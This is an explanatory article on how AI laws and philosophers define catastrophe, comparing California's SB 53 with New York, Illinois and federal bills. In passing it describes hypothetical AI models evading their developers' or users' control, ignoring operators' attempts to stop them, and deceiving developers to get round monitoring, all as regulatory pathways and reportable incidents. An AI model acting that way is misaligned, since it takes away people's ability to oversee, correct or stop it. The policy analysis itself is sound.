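# How AI Policy Defines Catastrophe: Death Counts, Dollar Damage, Irreversibility and Lost Potential

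## What a definition of catastrophe does

In AI policy, "catastrophe" and "catastrophic risk" have formal definitions that conflict. Legislators, AI companies, insurers, disaster agencies and philosophers have each written their own, for different purposes and in different units. Two imaginary events show how much these definitions can differ.

Suppose an attacker makes a nerve agent with expert-level help from an AI model and kills 60 people by releasing it in a railway station. Now suppose instead that governments hand one decision after another to AI systems until no vote, court or army can overrule them, and that nobody can ever undo this. Nobody is killed or hurt in the handover, and people keep their property. SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, sets its threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage (full text in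 the AGORA database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). SB 53 therefore covers the attack but not the handover. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed for the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The attack falls far short of that, because it leaves humanity's future about as open as before. The handover qualifies, at least if the world it locks in is much worse than the worlds people could otherwise have built.

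Most of these AI rules apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. SB 53 defines them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Many companies that build such models publish a frontier safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a framework. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework.

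### Four measures of harm

Deaths and injuries are the easiest measure to grasp, as when an engineered virus escapes and kills 3,000 people. A definition based on them needs a harm threshold, the amount of harm above which an event or risk counts, and authors have set very different thresholds. California's SB 53 uses 50 people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a paper on how AI disasters might unfold, gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as the scale of a catastrophic risk. Ord mentions a definition of global catastrophe as a single disaster that kills 10% of everyone alive, which today would mean more than 800 million people. He thinks the Black Death may have reached that threshold. The 1918 influenza spread almost everywhere but killed a few percent. The 10% figure is about sixteen million times California's.

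Measuring harm in dollars includes cases where no one is physically hurt, such as an AI agent corrupting a payment network's records and causing its customers to lose $2 billion. Much depends on what counts as a loss. SB 53 counts damage to or loss of property, tangible or intangible, so a wiped database fits, but wages lost to automation probably do not.

A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it or recover from it, whatever its size. Ord's example is the loss of an ecosystem, which need not kill anyone. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and, separately, by whether those people can recover. He called a risk "endurable" if they can and "terminal" if they cannot. A life sentence in prison is terminal for one person, while the thinning of the ozone layer was endurable even though it affected the whole world. Ranking harms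 by death count can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by irreversibility. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million people, yet classes it as a disaster that allows recovery.

Lost potential is the good future that an event makes permanently unreachable. In an example from Ord, everyone alive lives out a natural life, and then humanity painlessly disappears. No one dies early or loses money, but humanity's whole future is lost. Lost potential is always irreversible, but many irreversible harms cause little of it. For example, the extinction of one beetle species is permanent but would leave humanity's prospects almost unchanged.

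### The clauses around the number

Readers of a statute tend to look for the number. The other clauses often settle more cases.

The single-incident rule requires that the deaths or damage come from one event. If a model gives expert-level help to twenty unconnected poisoners and each kills ten people, 200 people die, four times the SB 53 figure, but on the ordinary reading of "incident" no single incident exceeds 50 deaths. The rule therefore excludes accumulative harm, which builds up through many small events. Insurers also group harms into single events. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI, describes a technology firm with a $5 million limit per claim that suffers a data breach and faces 50 lawsuits. The insurer treats the breach as one occurrence and owes at most $5 million, where fifty separate claims could have cost it $250 million. Grouping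 harms into one incident can bring them under California's rule, but in the insurance policy it caps what the victims' side can collect from the insurer.

A definition may also list pathways, the ways of causing harm that it covers. SB 53's three are, roughly, expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. If doctors follow a model's bad advice on dosage and 80 patients die, the toll is above the threshold, but the deaths fall outside the definition because they weren't caused in any of these ways.

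What counts as a catastrophic risk also depends on how the pathways connect to the harm threshold. The statute requires the deaths or damage to arise from an incident in which the model takes one of the three pathways. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a privacy think tank, instead lists the threshold and the three pathways as four alternatives joined by "or". On that reading, a model that slipped out of its developer's control and hurt nobody would already pose a catastrophic risk, so a company following the explainer would report far more than the law requires.

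A definition also needs a causal link between the model and the harm, which drafters can make loose or tight. SB 53 requires that the developer's conduct or model "materially contribute" to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts this with New York's RAISE Act, a bill whose 2025 text required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Suppose a group with two trained chemists uses a model to solve one hard step of an attack and saves a month. The model may well have contributed materially, but it is much harder to argue that the attack was a probable consequence of releasing a model to millions of people. Meta's framework, in METR's excerpts, uses a still narrower link by setting thresholds according to how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, a condition this model would not meet if the chemists could have managed with a textbook.

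Exclusions remove cases that would otherwise meet the definition. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, as well as lawful activity of the federal government. The nerve agent attack at the start of this section would not count as a catastrophe under the statute if the model supplied only a recipe that was already in print.

A definition can describe a risk beforehand or a harm afterwards, and people who work on the subject confuse the two often enough that Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* devotes a section to the difference. SB 53 uses a separate term for each. "Catastrophic risk" refers to harm that could happen, so a model that nobody has ever misused can pose one today. "Critical safety incident" refers mostly to events that have already happened, including harm that results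 when a catastrophic risk comes true.

The change of tense is harmless for deaths and dollars, because somebody can count them within weeks, but it is a serious problem for irreversibility and lost potential. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) considers a worldwide totalitarian takeover that looks permanent. An observer writing soon afterwards would call it an existential catastrophe, but cannot know that the regime will never fall. If the definition requires that the value really was lost, the observer has to wait, perhaps for centuries, to apply it. Greaves leans towards definitions based on expected value, which people can apply with the evidence they have. For legislators, permanence can work far better as a criterion in a duty to assess risks in advance than in a duty to report incidents within 15 days, as SB 53 requires.

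### What the definition is for

The same words can have very different consequences depending on the job they do in the text.

A definition of catastrophe may determine who is regulated. In the European Union's AI Act, the heavier duties fall on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must be highly capable to get that label, and must also actually pose a risk of the defined kind. On this reading, the definition of harm helps determine which models are regulated. In California it does not, because computing power determines which models count as frontier models, and annual revenue above $500 million determines which developers have the full set of duties. Raising the death threshold from 50 to 5,000 would not exempt any company.

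Such a change would instead affect what those companies must test for and report. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, publish summaries of the results and notify the state of critical safety incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, describes all three as based on transparency, frameworks and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. A fairly low threshold makes sense for that purpose, because leaving the state uninformed is worse than giving a company some unnecessary paperwork.

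No laboratory can measure whether a model will kill 50 people, so a company has to translate its definition of catastrophe into something it can test, such as whether a model helps a novice through the stages of making a known pathogen. METR describes how companies work backwards from a disaster to a plausible route, and from the route to a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers safeguards. This process is often imprecise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a graded review of the leading developers, faults their frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority.

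A definition of catastrophe has greater consequences when it determines whether the state can intervene. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft federal bill under which the government could stop the release or use of a model. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the trigger is an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 uses the same figures, but there a risk of that size leads to an assessment and some published paragraphs, while under the draft it could lead to a product being taken off the market. A judge in Washington would give the order, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The word "imminent" therefore matters most, because a model that might someday help an attacker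 would meet SB 53's definition but probably not the draft's.

Finally, a definition can determine who pays for a harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI because insurers write limits and exclusions into their policies. If a harm counts as a catastrophe, the insurer may not cover it, leaving the victims or the government to pay.

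### Covering and ranking

Each of these jobs involves a yes-or-no decision about what a rule covers. Deciding which risks deserve attention first is a separate task, and much of the disagreement over definitions comes from confusing the two.

A harm threshold sets a minimum, so a threshold of more than 50 deaths includes events that kill 51 people and events that kill 51 million. SB 53 uses this threshold, and a pandemic that wiped out humanity would meet it if a model had given expert-level help with the biological weapon that caused it. The small number therefore doesn't limit SB 53 to medium-sized disasters. Raising it to several million deaths would exclude smaller attacks without adding any larger ones.

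Ranking the risks above a floor requires a scale. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, rates the seriousness of a risk by its scope (how many people it affects, including future generations), its severity and its probability. At equal probability, existential risks rank as the most serious. From this he derives a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the chance of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it "as an aid to prioritization" for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. It would be close to useless as a reporting trigger because almost nothing would set it off, and even the railway station attack would go unreported.

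Expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, can rank risks without a view about the far future. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes it as the common basis for companies' misuse thresholds, counting only the harm that AI adds to what would have happened anyway. For example, a cyberattack with a 1 in 100 annual chance of killing 1,000 people has an expected toll of 10 deaths a year, while a pandemic with a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of killing 10 million has an expected toll of 100. Both exceed California's floor, but nothing in the floor would lead a company to put ten times as much effort into preventing the pandemic.

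SB 53's definition also excludes some risks, however much harm they could cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, as most people do. Under SB 53, however, some existential risks are not catastrophic risks, as the bloodless handover shows. Even when an extinction scenario runs through a listed pathway, the law applies only if the risk is "foreseeable and material." Bostrom thinks that most existential risk this century may lie in speculative scenarios whose probabilities nobody can state precisely, and he warns against treating them as negligible for that reason. A company lawyer could reasonably read "foreseeable and material" as excluding these scenarios.

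## California's SB 53: more than 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The year before, he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, state senator Scott Wiener. The new law depends on the term "catastrophic risk", and its definition includes a list of pathways followed by a list of exclusions. Most of that wording changed in the legislature, and comparing the versions is often the easiest way to see what a phrase does.

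### Risk, cause and size

A risk has to be "foreseeable and material" to count. The text that AGORA reproduces defines neither word and attaches no probability to the harm threshold, so a company knows how large a disaster must be before the law applies, but not how likely. A one-in-a-hundred chance of 60 deaths is surely material and a one-in-ten-billion chance surely isn't, but companies must use their own judgement for anything in between.

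The risk must come from a frontier developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which covers much more than products on sale. It includes a model that only the company's own engineers use, and a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) stored where a thief could reach it. Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted a provision stating that developers have no duties for models that outsiders have substantially modified, but legislators did not add one.

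The bill's causal requirement loosened as it was amended. Wiener's March 2025 version covered a risk that the developer's conduct "will result in" the casualties, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By July the wording was "materially contribute to", which also covers a model that was one cause among several.

The count of more than 50 people includes both deaths and serious injuries. On the natural reading, an attack that kills three people and seriously injures 48 passes the threshold, but one that kills exactly 50 and hurts nobody else does not. Summaries tend to leave out the injuries. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing that September, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* both describe the test as more than 50 deaths, which would exclude a gas attack that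 killed ten people and blinded 200. The act doesn't define "serious injury", and the victims need not be in California.

The alternative test is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Deaths and property damage can't be combined to meet a threshold, so a cyberattack that kills 45 hospital patients and destroys $900 million of equipment meets neither test. Falls in share value are excluded. If an attack on a stock exchange destroyed $300 million of records and reduced the value of shares by $50 billion, only the $300 million would count. The $1 billion threshold isn't adjusted for inflation, although SB 1047's dollar amounts would have been. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion in 24 years will buy about what $500 million buys now, so the law will gradually cover smaller disasters.

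The harm must also arise from "a single incident", another term the act leaves undefined. Suppose an extortion gang lets an AI agent run unsupervised and it cripples 40 hospitals over six weeks, at a cost of $30 million each, or $1.2 billion in total. The July draft would have covered this campaign because it included harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for that month's hearing. The enacted law covers it only if a court accepts that 40 break-ins were one incident. The developer's lawyers would argue that legislators removed the broader wording, and courts often give weight to that kind of history.

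### Pathways and exclusions

Unlike the number, SB 53's three pathways have a stated rationale. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what older technology such as search engines already poses. Assembly privacy committee staff argued that each pathway fits this advice because it describes something that used to require an expert.

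The weapons pathway requires "expert-level assistance" with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This excludes encyclopaedia-level answers and conventional explosives, so the pathway doesn't apply if a model helps someone design a truck bomb that kills 200 people. It probably also doesn't apply if a laboratory accidentally releases a virus that a model helped it build for a vaccine, since nobody made a weapon.

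The crime pathway covers a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and commits either a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The July draft was much broader because it covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, which included helping a human hacker. The law's supporters repeatedly cited AI-enabled hacking, so it is strange that the enacted definition excludes a cyberattack on a power company in which a criminal personally steers a model through every stage, however long the blackout lasts and whatever it costs.

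The list of crimes also shrank. SB 1047 and the March 2025 version of SB 53 both covered crimes of recklessness and gross negligence. An AI agent running a chemical plant might ignore an alarm and kill 60 people nearby. A human operator who did the same might well be guilty of manslaughter, which is not on the enacted list.

The plant case could still qualify under the evasion pathway if the agent had ignored its operators' attempts to stop it. This pathway requires no weapon or crime, only that the model evades the control of its developer "or user". A trading agent that shuts out its customer is therefore evading control even if the company that built it could still switch it off. An agent that is merely incompetent, while humans can step in at any time, is not evading control.

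One of SB 53's exclusions covers information that is already public, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, a general-purpose model trained on broad data. A company therefore cannot defend itself by pointing to a rival's chatbot. SB 1047 had a similar exclusion, but it covered only information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably get. SB 53 doesn't include that phrase, so a company could argue that a recipe is public even if only a patient specialist would find it.

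The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risk from lawful activity of the federal government. If the US Air Force lawfully uses a frontier model to pick targets and a strike kills 200 people, the risk of that strike does not count as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion doesn't cover a foreign army, a state police force or a federal agency acting illegally, so a company assessing the risk beforehand would have to guess whether the exclusion would apply. Under a separate clause, the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

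The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. It excludes almost nothing more, because the definition's main sentence already requires a material contribution.

### What depends on the definition

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", its equivalent of SB 53's "catastrophic risk". SB 53 contains no such ban. A large developer can find that its new model poses a catastrophic risk, publish a summary saying so, and release the model, as long as its own framework allows it. The July draft would have required the developer to publish its reasons for going ahead, but the enacted version dropped that requirement.

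The remaining duties concern documentation and reporting. A large developer must publish a frontier safety framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. These summaries are exempt from the public records law.

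The definition also limits SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements, which covers only statements about catastrophic risk. A false statement about a model's effect on elections, for example, would not break the rule. Readers of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a plain-language summary posted online, worried that the rule would teach companies to say nothing. The reply was that the required frameworks and reports make complete silence impossible. That is true of those documents, but companies could still stay silent in interviews and blog posts.

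The July draft protected a whistleblowing employee who reasonably believed that the company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. The enacted law protects one who reasonably believes that they pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. An engineer therefore needs some view on both whether more than 50 people could be hurt in one incident and how specific the danger is. Only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents qualify. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that this leaves out contractors, external auditors and most other staff. Unlike the rest of the act, the protection also applies to smaller models, as Wiener told legislators in CalMatters' record of the hearing.

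The penalty for breaking any of the publishing or reporting duties is at most $1 million per violation, a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that makes a risk catastrophic. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty.

### Critical safety incidents

A developer must report four kinds of event to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The legislature shortened the list of reportable events between July and September 2025.

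| Event | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission | Always reportable | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Reportable if harm results | The same |
| The developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury |
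| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Always reportable | Reportable only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

Theft of model weights or loss of control is reportable if even one person is injured, far below the 50-person threshold. But if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the world and nobody got hurt, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to tell California. A model that escaped and wiped $400 million of data without injuring anyone would not be reportable as a loss of control either. The whistleblower chapter repeats the list of incidents, but there theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage.

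Deception is the only kind of event that a developer must report before any harm has happened. The harm threshold still matters, because the developer must decide whether a model's lies to its engineers materially increased the risk of a disaster with more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

Staff of the Assembly privacy committee listed this narrowing among the changes made to meet opponents' concerns. In the same analysis, they wrote that reporting is meant to catch potential harms before they escalate into catastrophes. The narrowing is hard to reconcile with that purpose, because near misses can warn regulators before anyone is hurt, and the law now requires reports of theft and loss of control only after someone is hurt.

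### From "mass casualties" to 50

An early version of SB 1047 used the term "hazardous capability". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, this meant a model's ability to enable certain harms in a way that would be significantly harder without it. Those harms were a weapon that caused mass casualties, or $500 million of damage by cyberattack or autonomous crime. By June 2024 the term was "critical harm". The draft described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) counted damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents", whereas SB 53 requires the harm to come from a single incident.

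The bill that Newsom vetoed, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), set no death threshold and did not define "mass casualties". It counted mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon as critical harm. It also counted mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by attacks on critical infrastructure, including a "series of cyberattacks", or by a model committing crimes with limited human oversight. The definition extended to other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

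SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 in some respects and broader in others. A radiological bomb that contaminated a port and cost $5 billion without killing anyone would meet SB 53's threshold. Under SB 1047 it would have needed the catch-all clause, because the weapons clause had no dollar test. But the catch-all might have covered a bloodless seizure of power by AI systems, which SB 53 does not cover.

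The 50-person figure first appears in SB 53 itself. The March 2025 version set the threshold at more than 100 people or more than $1 billion in damage, and the July draft kept both figures. By September 5, the threshold had fallen to more than 50 people, while the dollar figure stayed the same. As a side effect, this doubled the amount of damage implicitly equated with one casualty, from $10 million in the July draft to $20 million in the enacted law.

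Nobody seems to have publicly explained why the casualty figure was halved to 50. The Assembly privacy committee listed 13 ways in which amendments had "narrowed" the bill, but left out this change, which widens the bill. The floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), repeats the list. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) gives the new figure without a reason. Senator Wiener's statements in these documents and the sponsors' letter of support explain why the law should cover hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but not why the threshold should be 50.

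The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom's expert group published in June 2025, is not the source either. Wiener's office revised the bill to "more closely align" with the report, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. But the bill's threshold was already 100 people in March, before the final report, and was still 100 in July. Committee staff quoted the report at length on marginal risk, the law's scope, transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers, but none of those passages suggests a casualty figure.

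The September amendments came out of talks between the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Wiener told the paper on September 17 that he could not recall many of the details. When it asked his staff for the reasons behind the amendments, their emailed reply began with "Unfortunately". The bill's supporters may have agreed to drop "scheme, or course of conduct", as opponents wanted, in exchange for the lower number, but this is only a guess.

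The law has no routine for revisiting the 50-person or $1 billion threshold, so the legislature will have to pass another bill to change either one. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". The expert group had urged policymakers to provide for updating their thresholds and even replacing the metrics, but that advice was about deciding which models a law covers, so the legislature can fairly say that it followed it.

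### Should a law name a number?

Companies want to know in advance what a law requires, and even SB 53's industry critics asked for more precision. In their letter, the trade groups called the whistleblower test subjective and wrote that "a brightline threshold is needed". A precise threshold also restrains officials. *Guide to SB 1047* imagines Newsom demanding that the attorney general shut down Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, over hostile posts, and the attorney general replying that the bill only deals with catastrophic harm. That defence fits SB 53 better than SB 1047, whose terms "mass casualties" and "comparable severity" would have left an ambitious attorney general some room for interpretation.

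A narrow scope also helps to win votes. Transformer's *Wiener* reports that Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of SB 1047's sponsors, promoted that bill by stressing that companies would have to test only for an "extraordinarily narrow" set of dangers. SB 53 passed the Assembly by 45 votes to 7, but its threshold explains little of that margin. By then legislators had also removed the bill's independent audits and cut its maximum fine by 90%, and it had never contained SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models.

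SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion do less to make the law checkable than they seem to. Brookings argues that the catastrophic risk standard turns abstract debates into a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate, but SB 53 imposes no general duty of care. It requires companies to publish a framework and follow it. Anyone can count casualties after a disaster, but the law applies almost entirely before one, when the count is a forecast. The two numbers are the definition's only exact terms, and the words around them ("foreseeable", "material", "expert-level", "meaningful", "incident") are all open to argument.

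The figure of 50 can be criticised as arbitrary, but any threshold treats similar cases differently. Harms below the threshold can still have legal consequences, because SB 53 adds to existing duties and leaves criminal and civil liability in place. A different figure of the same order wouldn't change a risk assessment much, because a model that can guide a novice to a working nerve agent can contribute to 51 deaths or 500. The figure matters more after a disaster. If a chemical attack with expert-level help from a model killed or seriously injured 70 people, the developer would have to report it under the enacted threshold, but not under the one in the July version of the bill.

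A vaguer standard would avoid the arbitrary line and could adapt as circumstances change, but nobody would know what it meant until a court ruled, probably after the first disaster. A law could also combine a number for ordinary cases with a catch-all, like SB 1047's, for harms that can't be quantified. SB 53 uses fixed numbers for the sake of certainty, which is defensible when the consequence is a published summary.

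The harder complaint is that nobody has said why the threshold should be in the tens of people rather than in single figures or the thousands. The lack of an explanation is tolerable in a disclosure law, but much less so if other drafters copy the figure into laws with stronger powers, as Anthropic did in its draft federal bill.

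## How New York, Illinois and Congress reused the formula

By the end of 2026, New York and Illinois had adopted California's harm threshold, and a bill with the same figures was pending in Congress. All of the texts below also set a property damage threshold of $1 billion. The consequences for a developer whose model poses a risk of that size vary greatly from one text to the next.

| Text | Deaths and serious injuries | Single-incident rule | Strongest consequence for a developer |
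|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 text | 100 or more | No | A ban on deploying the model |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 | Yes | Published assessments and incident reports |
| RAISE Act after March 2026 | More than 50 | Yes | Published assessments and incident reports |
| Illinois' SB 315 | More than 50 | Yes | A yearly independent audit |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | More than 50 | No | Outside verifiers judge its safeguards |
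| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | More than 50 | Yes | A federal order suspending the model |

### New York lowers the number and drops the ban

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still amending SB 53. The act barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", a term SB 1047 had also used. RAISE defined it as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

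Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it, and they did so in March 2026. The amendment adopted California's definition of "catastrophic risk", with its threshold of more than 50 people, and removed the ban. The lower threshold covers more disasters, but the obligation on developers is weaker. Under the 2025 text, a developer that foresaw an unreasonable risk of 100 deaths had to keep its model off the market, whereas under the amended act a developer that foresees a risk of 51 deaths has to assess it and publish a summary.

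California's wording changed the scope in other ways too. The amended act leaves out crimes of recklessness and gross negligence, which the 2025 text, like SB 1047, included. It also adds a separate pathway for a model that escapes control.

### Illinois sends in auditors

Illinois, whose governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, kept California's definition almost unchanged. The engrossed text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same threshold, pathways and exclusions, and the same four kinds of critical safety incident. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, while California allows 15 days.

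The main addition is that, from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency reports. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents and can't make payment depend on the result. It must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

An audit makes the definition matter more, because someone outside the company has to apply it. The framework must explain how the developer identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If a company tests whether its model helps with nerve agents but has no process for assessing whether it evades control, the auditor can point out that the definition lists evasion as a pathway. The auditor has nothing to report if the company never studies whether its model could slowly weaken democratic institutions,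 because the definition doesn't cover that harm. The audit also may not cover whether the thresholds are strict enough, so a company that sets a lax threshold, describes it accurately and follows it would probably pass.

Unlike California, Illinois has a routine for reconsidering the definition. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must report every year on critical safety incidents and recommend any updates to the act, which could include a different harm threshold.

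### The FRONTIER Act, clause by clause

The federal bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in June 2026. The draft also covered workforce training, cybersecurity and research, and it proposed overriding some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

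The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) used California's numbers but left out several of its limits. It had no single-incident rule, so the extortion campaign against 40 hospitals would have counted whether or not the break-ins were one incident. It didn't exclude falls in share value. Instead of a material contribution clause, it required the harm to be "a result of" the model's conduct, which might have been harder to prove when the model was one of several causes.

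Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced the larger draft's frontier AI provisions as a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It restored all three California clauses. The main sentence of the definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is nearly identical to SB 53's, but the weapons pathway differs more.

California's SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, whereas the federal FRONTIER Act covers "assistance that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. This closes much of a gap in California's law, which doesn't count a cyberattack if a human criminal directs the model throughout. Under the federal bill, the attack could count if the model gave non-public help in developing the malware. The bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", so a court would have to decide whether,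 for example, a convincing phishing email is one.

The new wording may also reopen a loophole. SB 53 lets a company disregard public information, but only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model. The FRONTIER Act repeats that exclusion, but its weapons pathway says only "publicly available". A company could argue that its model's help with a pathogen falls outside the pathway because a rival's chatbot gives the same help to anyone. A court might read the two clauses together and reject that argument, but California's wording rules it out.

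The bill keeps California's exclusions for lost share value and lawful federal activity. The second exclusion avoids a conflict with the federal government when it appears in a state law, but in this bill Congress would be exempting its own government's lawful uses, including military ones, from the definition.

The bill's list of critical safety incidents is much wider than California's. Any theft of model weights and any loss of control would count, even if nobody got hurt, and the developer would have 72 hours to report it to the Department of Commerce. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so an agent that kept working for five minutes after an engineer told it to stop might qualify. This vagueness seems acceptable, since a regulator that receives too many reports of near misses can narrow the category later.

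### What "acceptable" risk means

The FRONTIER Act tries to define how much catastrophic risk is too much, which California's law does not. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards reach an "acceptable" level. The bill defines that level as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

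Suppose a verifier estimates that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a pandemic that kills 10 million people, or an expected 1,000 deaths a year. If the model's help with drug research is expected to save 5,000 lives a year, its safeguards are acceptable. They remain acceptable even if a cheap extra filter would halve the risk of the pandemic, because the test compares only total benefits with total risk, regardless of what one more precaution would achieve.

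The comparison also treats harms and benefits differently. Only harms that pass the threshold in a single incident, by a listed pathway, count as risks. If the model helps twenty unconnected poisoners kill ten people each, those 200 deaths don't count as a risk, but 200 lives saved one at a time across twenty hospitals count as a benefit.

The bill also doesn't explain how to measure the size of a catastrophe, which matters a great deal for the worst ones. If a verifier counts only people alive today, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction equals about 8,000 expected deaths, and a model's benefits could outweigh that. A verifier who also counted the lost potential of future generations would reject almost any model with that risk. The choice could therefore decide whether a company's safeguards are approved. It hardly affects a company's duties under SB 53, because 51 deaths and extinction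 both exceed the same threshold.

### Powers that depend on the definition

The bill's strongest provision would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days, though a ruling on a developer's appeal could end it sooner. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Courts could not review a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds.

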